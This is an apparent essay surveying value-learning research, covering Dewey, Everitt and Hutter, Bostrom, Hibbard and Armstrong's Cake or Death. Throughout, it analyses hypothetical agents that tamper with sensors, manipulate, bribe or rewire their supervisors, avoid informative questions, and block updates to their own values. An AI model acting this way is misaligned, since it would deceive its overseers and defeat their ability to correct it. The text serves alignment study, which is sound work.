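*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) makes the same substitution for agents that learn reward functions. Dewey's argument about rewriting therefore still applies, but the agent protects $\bar U$, which includes the rules for learning, rather than any one candidate in the pool. If some action would make an easily satisfied candidate look correct, $\bar U$ may score the resulting history highly. The paper shows that an agent that can rig its learning process may even act in a way that is certain to lose reward under every candidate reward function.

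*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether an agent would raise its expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Its example is a program that learns from human corrections to flag pictures of the number nine. A straightforward version of Dewey's agent might well press the button, since doing so could make people approve of every flag. The post's solution is to have the program predict its future corrections with a model that leaves out any influence it has on them, even if that model is wrong.

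The post also raises a practical difficulty. No real agent can consider every history to the end of its life, so it might look only $N$ steps ahead. Such an agent would want to alter itself to look only $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, then $N-2$, because if it kept looking $N$ steps ahead, it would start to work for things that its present self does not count. It would therefore defend its designers' approximation as if it were the real goal.

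The pool also strengthens Everitt and Hutter's objection. A candidate that equates utility with whatever the sensor reports will always agree with the reward the agent receives, so no evidence can count against it. In their model, a single conflicting reading eliminates a candidate. If the supervisor mistypes a four for a spotless office, the agent discards a candidate that gives spotless offices a ten but keeps the one that assigns high utility to self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter thought, however, that candidates that favor self-delusion might start with too little probability to affect what the agent does.

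### Can the agent shift the probabilities?

Dewey did not think that his value learner would look for evidence that its goals were easy to achieve. In a footnote, he claimed that as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms, the agent's actions cannot "purposefully increase or decrease" the probability of any utility function. This claim applies the conservation of expected evidence to values, but the axioms alone do not guarantee it.

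Before acting, the agent expects its eventual probability for a candidate $U$ to be the left side of

$$\sum_H P_1(H\mid a)\,P_2(U\mid H)=P(U\mid a)=P(U).$$

The first equality holds if $P_1$ and $P_2$ come from one joint distribution over histories and utility functions. The second holds if the choice of action does not affect which utility function is correct. Dewey's claim is true when both conditions hold, but either can fail even if every probability satisfies the axioms.

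Everitt and Hutter give an example in which the two distributions are inconsistent. A chess-playing agent has two candidate utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has a probability of 2/3 and is correct, and 1 under the second. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports a reward of 1. Its predictive distribution accounts for the tampering, so the agent is certain it will see a 1. Under its other distribution, that 1 is an accurate evaluation of a lost game, which is possible only if the second candidate is correct. The agent therefore expects to become certain that losing is good, and values cheating at 1.

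An agent with a single joint distribution would know that a fixed sensor reports 1 under either candidate, so it would learn nothing from the reading. Losing would be worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent would prefer the neutral position.

They also proved that a learner of this kind chooses the same actions as a reward maximiser. Once it has seen reward $r$ in state $s$, the only candidate utility functions left are those with $u(s)=r$. The average utility they assign to the state is therefore $r$, whatever their probabilities, so each action's expected utility equals its expected reward.

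They then wrote down a joint distribution that would avoid the mismatch:

$$P(u,s,\check r,r\mid a)=P(u)\,P(s\mid a)\,P(\check r\mid s,u)\,P(r\mid s,\check r).$$

From left to right, the factors give the probability that $u$ is correct, that the action leads to state $s$, that the teacher gives score $\check r$, and that the agent receives $r$. The action does not appear in the first factor, so the agent cannot change which function is correct. Everitt and Hutter thought that an agent maximising the teacher's score $\check r$ would probably not wirehead. But designers would have to specify the last factor, which describes how every state of the world distorts the score before it reaches the agent, and Everitt and Hutter feared that this would usually be too hard. The model also assumes that the teacher always scores the state correctly, so it covers tampering with a sensor but not intimidation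 of the teacher.

The other condition fails if the agent can change what it is trying to learn. Suppose the designers tell the robot that the correct utility function is whichever the supervisor endorses on Friday. She is equally likely to endorse filing papers or leaving them where they are, but a week of persuasion would make her 90 per cent likely to endorse filing. The robot can predict all this with one coherent probability distribution and still deliberately raise the probability that she endorses filing from 50 to 90 per cent. In his later Cake or Death counterexamples, Armstrong examines what a learner does when it can steer its values.

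Readers of Bostrom's book argued about the same condition. *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group post, imagines an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might want to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something hidden, so tricking the owner into repeating it would only make the clue less useful. One commenter objected that the owner's shout of "Friendly!" causes an action to become a positive example, so torturing the owner until he shouts is a valid generalisation from the training data. The reply was that the shout makes the action a training example but doesn't make it friendly.

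The reply is correct if the agent's model represents friendliness separately from the word. The commenter was worried about how the agent would come to have such a model when friendliness and the word always occur together in its training data. The office robot has the same problem with the keyboard. Dewey's formula does not solve this problem, because the designers have to solve it themselves when they choose the pool and $P_2$.

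### Bostrom's sealed envelope

Bostrom treated value learning as one of the main approaches in his chapter on giving machines values. He imagined someone writing a description of some values, sealing it in an envelope, and building an agent whose final goal is to realise whatever the description says. The agent does not know what is inside, but it can guess that "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" is more likely than an instruction to cover all lakes with plastic bags. As it learns, the agent changes its beliefs about the goal but keeps the same goal.

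Such an agent has a reason to find out what its goal is, because knowing would help it pursue almost any goal. It also has a reason to be careful. If it thinks the note may well be about human welfare, it will avoid exterminating people for their resources, because it could not undo the damage if it later found that it was right.

Bostrom's version of the formula averages over possible worlds $w$ instead of histories:

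$$\arg\max_a\sum_w P(w\mid Ea)\sum_U U(w)\,P(\mathcal V(U)\mid w).$$

$E$ is the agent's evidence, and $\mathcal V(U)$ is the proposition that $U$ meets a criterion set by the designers, such as being the function described in the envelope. Using a utility function helps with sensor tampering because a world in which the robot has taped a photograph over its camera differs from one with a clean office, even if the two look the same to the robot.

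Replacing rewards with a utility function does not stop the agent from changing whatever its goal refers to. If the goal is to satisfy a note in an envelope, the agent could replace the note with one that asks for something easier, such as that every integer should have a larger one. Bostrom's answer was to refer to the note as it was at a particular time, because the agent cannot later change what it said then. But the designers would also have to define time. If they defined it by the movements of a clock, the agent could turn back the hands.

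Even a secure reference would leave the agent free to interpret the note in a way its author did not intend. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent agent would probably know what the author meant, but that its design might not make it care. In a realistic case there would be no note, and the agent would have to infer the values from existing things that contain the information, such as human brains. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to use value learning to give a machine plausible human values.

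## Hibbard's warning that a machine would change what people value

Bostrom's agent could make its task easier by replacing the note in the envelope. Hibbard concluded in 2012 that an agent told to satisfy living people could make its task easier by changing those people. He was writing about a proposal he had first published eleven years earlier.

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines values instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones. The powerful machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement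 when they were unhappy.

Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He recommended a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each of her children. He did not consider a machine that kept everyone alive and made them easier to please.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky attacked the proposal on different grounds in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a machine trained to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a powerful enough machine might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these assumptions contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a person.

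In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky granted that an intelligent machine could tell molecular smiley faces from human smiles, but denied that it would therefore classify them as Hibbard wished. Suppose the training examples of happiness are three human smiles, and the counterexamples are dogs, cats and boats. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits these examples just as well as a rule that excludes them. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and extra intelligence does not guarantee that it will generalise as its designers hoped. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky argued that nobody would correct the mistake in time, because a machine too weak to make molecular faces would never receive a frown for making them.

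By then Hibbard had given up on fixing the machine's concept of happiness in advance. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned. Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that people overwhelmingly agree that a smiley face is not a human, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this too. That is a reasonable answer to the molecular faces, provided the machine does not tamper with the people whose agreement it needs.

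In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky came closer to this second danger. He wrote that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would please its programmers only while it was weak, and that once it was strong enough, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles. But someone whose face is wired into a smile may not be happy, so a designer might still hope to solve the problem by measuring happiness itself.

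In 2008, Hibbard restated the machine's goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He now called the argument about smiley faces moot.

Better training examples might stop a machine from misclassifying happiness, but they would not fix the fault that Hibbard conceded, because the people it modified really would be satisfied and a perfect detector would confirm it. In 2006, Hibbard had challenged Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design that would recognise emotions as accurately as any human, give the dead the lowest possible score, put extra weight on unhappiness, and model what made each person happy in the long term. None of these features would stop the machine from altering people, and the model of their long-term happiness would help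 it do so.

### An agent that watches and an agent that acts

Hibbard replaced the 2001 idea in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which won a Singularity Institute prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper starts from the problem that people cannot accurately write down their own values. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with an experiment in which men chose the face they preferred from two photographs. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many happily explained why they had chosen it.

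Hibbard thought that a machine could learn values statistically, as translation programs had learned languages from large samples of text. But learning values this way would take a powerful machine, and a powerful machine is safe only if it already has the right values. He tried to avoid this circularity by dividing the work between two agents.

The first agent only learns. From a history $h_0$ of people's behaviour, it finds the program $q$ that maximises

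$$P(h_0\mid q)\,4^{-|q|}.$$

The first factor is the probability that the program would produce the observations in that history, given the actions in it. The second favours short programs, as in AIXI. The history must include actions so that the agent can learn how people respond to them. Hibbard did not allow this agent to act, so other AI systems of about human ability act in its place. Each talks to one person and has no contact with the other systems, so none builds a model of society as a whole. After a period that the designers choose, the first agent reports the best program it has found.

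Hibbard proved that this agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The quantity it maximises depends only on the program and a completed history, so a false report cannot increase it. The agent also makes no predictions, so it cannot take the effects of its report into account. The proof does not cover the systems that talk to people. Hibbard assumed those systems were safe.

The second agent acts in the world, and uses the finished model as a simulated society. To evaluate a possible future $z$, it runs the simulation forward and asks each simulated person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. This allows it to collect judgments on far more situations than anyone would think of when writing down their values. Let $D$ be the set of people, and let $u_d^{\text{later}}(z)$ be the rating that person $d$ gives with the values they hold in that future. The average is

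$$u(z)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d^{\text{later}}(z).$$

This function scores a model of the world, so the agent gains nothing by faking its observations. But it can still raise the average by changing the people who supply the ratings. Hibbard saw that it would be motivated to do this, and compared the problem to Dewey's argument about reward maximisers. In his book he calls this "corrupting the reward generator" and gives the 2001 proposal as an example. In a drawing, a machine that is rewarded for helping a man operates on his brain so that it will be rewarded whether or not it helps him.

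### Scoring the future by present values

Hibbard's solution was to replace $u_d^{\text{later}}(z)$ with $u_d^{0}(z)$, the rating that person $d$ would give with the values they held when the second agent was created. The agent runs two copies of the simulation, one containing the person as they were at that time and the other containing the future. It connects them so that the earlier person can look around the future, listen to it and rate it. The agent's later actions cannot change who that earlier person was.

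Suppose an office supervisor rates a properly cleaned office at 0.9 and a cluttered one at 0.3. When her robot tries to clean, it succeeds half the time and otherwise ruins her papers, an outcome she rates at 0. The robot can instead leave the clutter alone, and it can also persuade her that clutter is creative, after which she would rate the cluttered office at 0.95.

| Plan | Expected rating by her later values | Expected rating by her values at creation |
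|---|---|---|
| Try to clean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Leave the clutter | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Persuade her, then leave the clutter | 0.95 | 0.30 |

A robot that uses her later values will persuade her, even if it would never fail at cleaning, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. If it instead uses the values she held when it was created, it will try to clean.

The fix removes the robot's reason to change her values to get a better rating, but it does not rule out persuasion. If talking her into a new outlook kept her out of the way and so raised the chance of successful cleaning from 50 to 80 per cent, the plan would score 0.72 by her original values. The robot would then persuade her, unless her earlier self disliked that future enough to rate it lower.

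Hibbard had the designers compile a fixed list of the people alive when the second agent is created, for the same reason he fixed their values. If nine of ten people rate the future at 0.5 and one rates it at 0.1, the average is 0.46. An agent that could add people to the list could create 90 who rate everything at 1, raising the average to 0.946 without helping any of the original ten. Hibbard also adjusted the average so that improving a low rating counts for more than improving a high one by the same amount.

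Hibbard argued that this design would at least prevent the worst outcome, human extinction. Every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible rating, so the agent's utility function will also assign it a very low value, and the agent will not cause it as a side effect of another plan. The argument is strong if the simulated people are accurate. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof that the agent would avoid all unintended behaviour. The simulated people only look at a future instead of living in it, and real human values do not meet the conditions that a utility function requires.

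### When the values go out of date

An agent's fixed values become a problem as people change. In his book, Hibbard asks whether we would want our present world run by the prejudices of past centuries. The 2012 paper suggests that the agent should periodically relearn people's values and redefine its utility function, but warns that this carries its own risks. The book goes further and says the agent must do so. The people on the list would also decide by consensus whom to add to it.

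Hibbard and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave proofs that an agent will leave its utility function alone. Those proofs assume that the agent chooses whether to change the function, so they don't apply to an agent whose designers build in the updates. Such an agent has to update even if its current function gives the result a low score.

Hibbard called this an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. It can arise even if people never change their minds, since the agent's model of them is approximate and should improve with more data. An agent that judges the future by its current utility function may try to remove the updates to that function from its program, which would make its mistakes about people's values permanent. Hibbard noted that Armstrong's "motivated value selection" is one case of this, and that an agent made to obey a constraint has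 a similar reason to remove it.

Suppose the office supervisor is starting to like clutter without any influence from the robot. By her present values, a future in which the robot keeps trying to clean scores 0.45, and one in which it updates and leaves the clutter scores 0.3. The robot therefore has a reason to block the update or, if it cannot, to stop her from changing her mind. Scoring by present values removes one motive for manipulating her, but combining it with planned updates creates another.

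The two-stage design helps a little, because the designers can let the first agent watch for longer and so start the second with a more accurate utility function. Hibbard's fuller answer was a "self-modeling" agent, which looks back over its history, calculates how well each past action turned out by the values people held just before that action, and learns to predict the value of its next action. Because the values in these calculations change as people do, the agent learns the updating procedure as part of what it is trying to maximise, and has less reason to remove it.

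On its own, this would bring back the incentive to change people, so Hibbard added a filter. Let $V_0$ be the value of the events that followed an action, as judged by people just before it, and let $V_n$ be the value of the same events as judged by people $n$ steps later. The difference

$$\delta_n=V_n-V_0$$

measures how much of the apparent improvement comes from a change in the judges. The strictest version of the filter requires $\delta_n$ to be zero or less at every later step. Looser versions apply the limit to its average or its trend. An action that fails the test gets a value of 0. Persuading the supervisor to like clutter gives a difference of 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, so the robot learns that such persuasion is worthless.

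The filter would also penalise a robot that taught her how a filing system works, if she came to value tidy files more as a result. The filter measures the direction in which her ratings move, so it cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation, and it would pass an action that left her less satisfied with the same office. Penalising such teaching is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's hope that advanced AI would give people a better education and that their values would develop with it.

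Hibbard did not claim to have proved that this agent would keep to its designers' intentions. He thought such a proof was unlikely for a machine with limited resources in the physical world, and recommended estimating and reducing the probability of failure instead. He listed eight mechanisms in the complete design and warned that a proposal this complex probably contained errors.

### The comparison with *Human Compatible*

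Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared his largely forgotten paper with Russell's new book and saw their agreement as a form of vindication. Russell had proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard found all three principles in his own design. The two proposals differ most on uncertainty, because Hibbard's second agent starts to act only after the first has learned a model of everyone's values, whereas Russell wanted machines to act cautiously while they were still unsure. Hibbard also acknowledged that he should have cited the research on inverse reinforcement learning.

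Both men thought people could judge possible futures by seeing them. Russell suggested films of future lives, and Hibbard, who had worked on computer visualisation, preferred interactive simulations. Hibbard also agreed wholeheartedly with Russell's warning against using AI to engineer people's preferences, but he left open how people today would rate futures in which their values had changed, and his design depends on the answer. Someone who would hate to be talked into liking clutter would give that future a low rating, so the machine would have a reason not to change her tastes. But a smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes might give a high rating to a future in which the machine has removed the desire.

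## Why an agent still learning its values has reason to manipulate the learning

Hibbard's updating agent could have a reason to block its updates because it judged them by the values it already had. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argued that the same conflict can arise whenever an agent acts on some values while learning others. He used the term "motivated value selection" for an agent's use of its present values to influence which values it learns.

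Learning facts does not usually create this conflict. If the office robot has to learn where the supervisor keeps her files, it gains nothing by making itself believe the wrong answer, because it would then go to the wrong cabinet and fail at its task. But if it has to learn whether she wants the papers filed at all, it will judge its success by whatever it concludes. If it wrongly concludes that she likes clutter, it will leave the papers unfiled and count that as success.

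Designers cannot avoid the conflict by starting the agent with no values, because it would then have no reason to learn or do anything else. Most starting values give the agent a reason to resist having them replaced, as Omohundro had argued. Armstrong thought the conflict would be strongest in an agent that learns while it works, because it acts on its interim values and has many chances to influence what it learns.

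Armstrong pointed out that an agent that learns its values by asking people questions, and understands them well enough to predict their answers, could influence those answers in quite ordinary ways. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or especially alert, and ask ambiguous or leading questions. It could also choose its examples. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from a few simple cases could present whichever version leads to the rule it prefers. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

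The 2014 online post *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that an agent could change the order in which it processes evidence. Programmers would find this hard to detect, because the agent might understand its own updating better than they did.

Several of these methods require neither a lie nor a threat. For example, the robot could influence the answer by choosing to ask its question at four o'clock on a Friday. Nobody reading the transcript would object to the timing, because the robot has to ask at some time of day.

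### An agent that will not ask

Armstrong studied the problem in an agent that maximises expected utility. Like Dewey's value learner, it has a set of candidate utility functions, and it picks

$$\arg\max_a\sum_w P(w\mid e,a)\sum_u u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w).$$

Here $e$ is the agent's evidence so far, $w$ is a possible world, and $C(u)$ is the proposition that $u$ is the correct utility function. "Correct" means whatever the designers have programmed the agent to count as correct, such as what its programmer tells it. Armstrong did not assume there is a true morality for the agent to discover.

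He tried the formula on a thought experiment called Cake or Death, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each possibility a 50 per cent probability. One candidate utility function, $u_c$, gives a point for every cake, and the other, $u_d$, gives a point for every death. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, but it can first ask its programmer which is right. Asking carries no penalty, and the agent will fully accept the answer.

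Armstrong began with a common variant of the formula, in which $P(C(u)\mid e,a)$ replaces $P(C(u)\mid w)$. The probability then depends only on the agent's evidence and its action. Before asking, the agent does not know what the programmer will say, so it assigns each candidate a probability of 50 per cent in every future, even those in which the programmer has already answered.

| Future | What the agent makes | Value by its present beliefs | Value by its beliefs in that future |
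|---|---|---|---|
| Asks and hears "cake" | One cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks and hears "death" | Three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| Does not ask | Three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two answers are equally likely, so by the agent's present beliefs asking is worth the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask, and kills three people. If it uses the original formula, it values each future by the probabilities it would hold in that future, and asking is worth the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. Armstrong had worked this out in a 2012 online post, *Cake, or death!*, where asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth 1.5.

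He called the mistake the naive Cake or Death problem. An agent that makes this mistake can never gain by asking. Without an answer, it does whatever its present beliefs rank highest. An answer can only leave that choice unchanged or replace it with one that those beliefs rank no higher. If asking had even a small drawback, the agent would never ask. The sandwich drone in the earlier discussion of Dewey's formula has the same problem when it uses its present probabilities, but a drone that refuses to check an address does much less harm.

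### An agent that already knows the answer

The corrected formula can still fail if the agent foresees what the programmer will say. Suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake", but its rule for learning values counts only answers it has received. Until it asks, it still gives cake and death equal probability of being the right value. Asking now leads to one cake, which is worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent again avoids the question and kills three people.

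Armstrong called this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem and compared it to plausible deniability. An office robot might do something similar after reading emails in which the supervisor complains about unfiled papers. If its rule counts only direct instructions, it will stay undecided, leave the papers where they are, and have a reason to avoid her.

The incentive reverses when the agent foresees a convenient answer. If it could bake three cakes or cause only one death, and expected the programmer to say "cake", asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then sacrifice anything worth less than 1.5 to get that answer. Armstrong warned that these sacrifices could include some that are very painful for humanity.

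*Cake, or death!* attributes the incentive to manipulate to a badly designed $P(C(u)\mid w)$, the probability that utility function $u$ is correct given world $w$. The agent changes its beliefs about values when it hears an answer, but not when it learns what the answer would be. It can therefore choose between two sets of values by deciding whether to ask.

### Conservation of expected ethics

With ordinary beliefs, by contrast, someone who knows that a reliable thermometer is about to read 30 degrees already believes that it is hot. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that a learner's expected future belief equals its present one. This equality assumes that the agent's belief after an observation will be the belief it now holds conditional on that observation. A Bayesian agent meets this assumption for facts. But its values change by whatever rule its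 designers write, and that rule need not match its present conditional beliefs, so the designers have to impose the equality themselves.

Armstrong applied the equality to $C(u)$. For every candidate $u$ and every action $a$, he required

$$\mathbb E\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u)).$$

He named this condition conservation of expected ethics. It means that no action, including doing nothing, changes the agent's expected belief about which values are correct. The condition restricts the agent's learning rule and does not directly forbid any action.

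An agent that meets the condition can still learn a great deal. If the programmer is equally likely to give either answer, asking will move the agent's belief that cake is right from 50 per cent to either 0 or 100, and the average remains 50. But if the agent knows that the answer will be "cake", asking is certain to move its belief from 50 to 100, which breaks the condition. To meet the condition, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain that cake is right. It then places no value on three deaths, so it bakes one cake whether or not it asks.

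Armstrong noted the resemblance to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1984 principle that someone who knows what her future probability estimates will be should adopt them now. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a later paper by Armstrong and three DeepMind researchers, uses the term "unriggability" for a property that stops an agent from steering its learning towards an easier goal.

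### When the right option is the hard one

An agent can meet this condition and still have a reason to avoid statements that combine values with facts. To show this, Armstrong changed the example so that the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is which but will find out before it has to act. If it learns nothing else, it will make three of whichever is easier to make. That has an even chance of being the right thing to make, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

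Now suppose a reliable source tells the agent that the moral option is the hard one. Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will know what is right, but it can make only one, so its expected utility falls to 1. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid the source. If it instead foresees hearing that the moral option is the easy one, its expected utility from listening is 3, and it has a strong reason to seek the source out.

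The condition does not prevent this because the example treats cake and death alike. The table shows how strongly the agent believes in cake if it foresees the news about the hard option.

| | If cake is easy | If cake is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After asking | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Conservation of expected ethics compares only the averages, which agree. But anyone who knew whether cake was easy could predict exactly how asking would change the agent's belief. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to cover every fact $h$:

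$$\mathbb E\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h).$$

The two rows must now match in every column. If asking would make the agent certain that cake is wrong when cake is easy to make, it must already be certain of this before it asks. Whether or not it asks, it will then make one of whichever is harder to make, and its expected utility will be 1. As far as Armstrong knew, nobody had published a version of this condition before.

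An agent that treated the right values as an ordinary hidden fact would not have needed a special rule. Learning that the moral option is the hard one might lower its expected utility, but it could not gain by avoiding news it could already predict, because it would believe whatever it knew a reliable source was going to say. Armstrong's agent can protect its extra half point only because it can know what the source will say without believing it.

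### Answers made at random

In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) returned to the simpler condition and showed another way an agent could satisfy it while behaving badly. The agent in the example learns its values from people's answers to questions. It could ask casually or emphatically, or not ask at all. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, they remain equally likely in every case, so the expected belief does not change.

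In Cake or Death, the agent can even benefit from rewiring people. If it accepts a rewired answer as readily as an honest one, rewiring people at random has an expected utility of 2, the same as asking them and half a point more than staying ignorant. The agent gains because settling the question lets it pursue a single goal. If the programmer were away for a week, the agent would have a reason to rewire somebody else.

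The conditional version helps if it conditions on the answer that people would have given without interference. Among people who would have said "cake", asking honestly leads the agent to conclude "cake" every time, rewiring them at random does so half the time, and reversing their answers never does. A learning rule that meets the conditional version cannot allow these differences, so it cannot treat rewired answers as evidence.

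Ryan Carey, commenting on the 2016 post, noted that philosophers already had a name for a principle similar to conservation of expected ethics. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) had proposed Desire Reflection, based on the idea that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short proof that a matching principle for beliefs entails the one for desires, provided that people change their minds because of evidence and not something like a knock on the head. The proof does not cover the agents in Armstrong's examples, because their values change when they hear a particular word even if they already knew they would hear it, so the change is not a response to evidence.

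### What this means for Dewey's formula

Armstrong remarked in a footnote that Dewey's 2011 paper mixes the two kinds of conditioning that separate the naive agent from the corrected one. In Dewey's formula, the probability that a utility function is correct, $P_2(U\mid H)$, depends on the complete history of what the agent does and observes. The history in which the agent asks and hears "cake" differs from the one in which it asks and hears "death", so the formula can give each its own probabilities. Asking is then worth 2, and the agent avoids the naive mistake.

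If the agent doesn't ask, a world in which the programmer would have said "cake" and a world in which he would have said "death" may produce the same history. Dewey's formula then has to use the same probabilities for both, based only on the agent's evidence, much as the naive formula does. This is reasonable if the agent has no idea what the programmer thinks. It causes trouble if the agent's earlier observations have already revealed the answer, because the designers may have written a $P_2$ that depends on what the programmer says and not on such clues.

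The sophisticated case is also a counterexample to Dewey's claim that the usual axioms of probability stop an agent from deliberately raising the probability of a utility function. In each history, the agent's probabilities for cake and death lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, yet it can set the probability for cake to either 50 or 100 per cent by choosing whether to ask. For Dewey's claim to hold, the agent must also satisfy conservation of expected ethics.

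Dewey's formula reduces here to a single utility function, which gives 1.5 to three deaths caused in ignorance and 1 to a cake baked on instructions. An agent that avoids the programmer maximises this function correctly. It is not confused about its goal in this case either, so greater intelligence would not lead it to notice a mistake. The designers made the mistake when they chose $P_2$.

### Treating the correct values as a hidden fact

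One reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that the sophisticated problem would disappear if Armstrong defined a possible world differently. His worlds contain only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. The reader preferred worlds that specify what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. Such a world includes the answer the programmer would give if asked, and the agent can base its values on that answer without hearing it.

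Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) developed a similar remedy in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They traced the failures Armstrong described to two causes. First, the agent's overall utility function changes as it gathers information, so it can foresee making later choices that are poor by its present function. Second, its beliefs about values can be inconsistent with its beliefs about the world, so it can predict an answer to a question about values without drawing the obvious conclusion about those values.

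They solved this by describing the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. The correct utility function is part of the hidden state. In their version of Cake or Death, baking a cake earns 1 if the hidden state is "cake", killing earns 3 if it is "death", and everything else earns 0. If the two states are equally likely and the agent does not discount the future, baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2.

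The agent in this model cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information, because the objective never changes. If it learns that a companion would answer "cake", it has learned something about the hidden state, and killing loses its value even if the companion never speaks. This addresses both causes that Abel and colleagues identified.

The designers still have to specify which utility functions are possible and how people's answers depend on them. Abel and colleagues hoped that existing methods for learning from demonstrations, feedback and language could supply part of this. Their learner is "idealized", as they called it, because finding the best policy for its decision process is uncomputable if the process has no time limit and intractable even if it has one.

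Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this reward function makes killing three people morally right in one of the two states. They compare an agent with this reward function to one that does not know whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or commit suicide, and sensibly asks before doing either. In their view, asking first is sensible because it maximises expected reward, and is only incidentally moral.

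This is a fair criticism of Cake or Death as a model of ethics. It weakens Armstrong's argument less, since he was asking whether an agent can gain by steering what it learns. His argument would work just as well if the choice were between two kinds of filing. But the criticism shows how little his conditions cover. An agent could meet them perfectly and still kill people because its programmer told it to. Armstrong acknowledged that getting an agent to converge on good values was the much bigger part of the challenge.

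### Where the condition runs into difficulty

Armstrong did not know how to build a general agent that met the conditional version. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for facts and for each utility function being correct, then adjust them until the equalities held. He was unsure whether this would work in general or whether a few extreme values would distort the result.

He also suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful, and suggested that designers might have to limit the facts it applies to. For example, let $h$ be the fact that the office robot's supervisor says "file them". Her words are good evidence of what she wants if the robot asked her honestly, but very weak evidence if it bribed her to say them. A sensible learner should draw different conclusions in the two cases, but the condition requires the same expected belief whatever the robot did. Limiting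 $h$ to facts that the robot cannot affect, such as what she would have said without the bribe, removes this conflict, but the designers then have to specify which facts those are.

An agent that met the condition would also have no special interest in learning about values. It would ask questions only when the answers might improve its decisions, and if it could not affect the world, it would not care whether its values changed. Designers might prefer an agent that actively tries to learn its values, at least at first, but adding a desire to learn breaks the balance in the equations. For example, if the agent expected someone to contradict its earlier teachers and make it "unlearn" some of its values, it would have a reason to avoid that person. Armstrong thought designers could still start with the balanced agent, because they could then estimate precisely how the added desire would change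 its behavior.

He had no working example of such an agent, so in the second half of the paper he turned to a different design, which does not assign probabilities to values and is indifferent to having them changed.

### Manipulation among the other problems of value learning

Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a technical report from MIRI, discussed manipulation alongside several other difficulties. Soares considered a system that learns which outcomes are good from examples that people have labelled. Such a system may generalise badly even if it has no influence over the labels. Soares retold a machine-learning parable about a program that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without them on a sunny one, and the program had learned to recognise brightness. Similarly, a system trained on examples of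 happy and suffering people might learn to value machines that imitate happy people, because nobody had thought to include examples of such machines labelled as worthless.

The system could ask its operators about cases that the examples leave open, but it would first have to recognise which cases matter. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether people need to have brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

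The system's goal may also lose its clear meaning if its model of the world changes. If programmers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms and the system later describes the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, its model may no longer contain carbon atoms. It would then have to work out that the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons.

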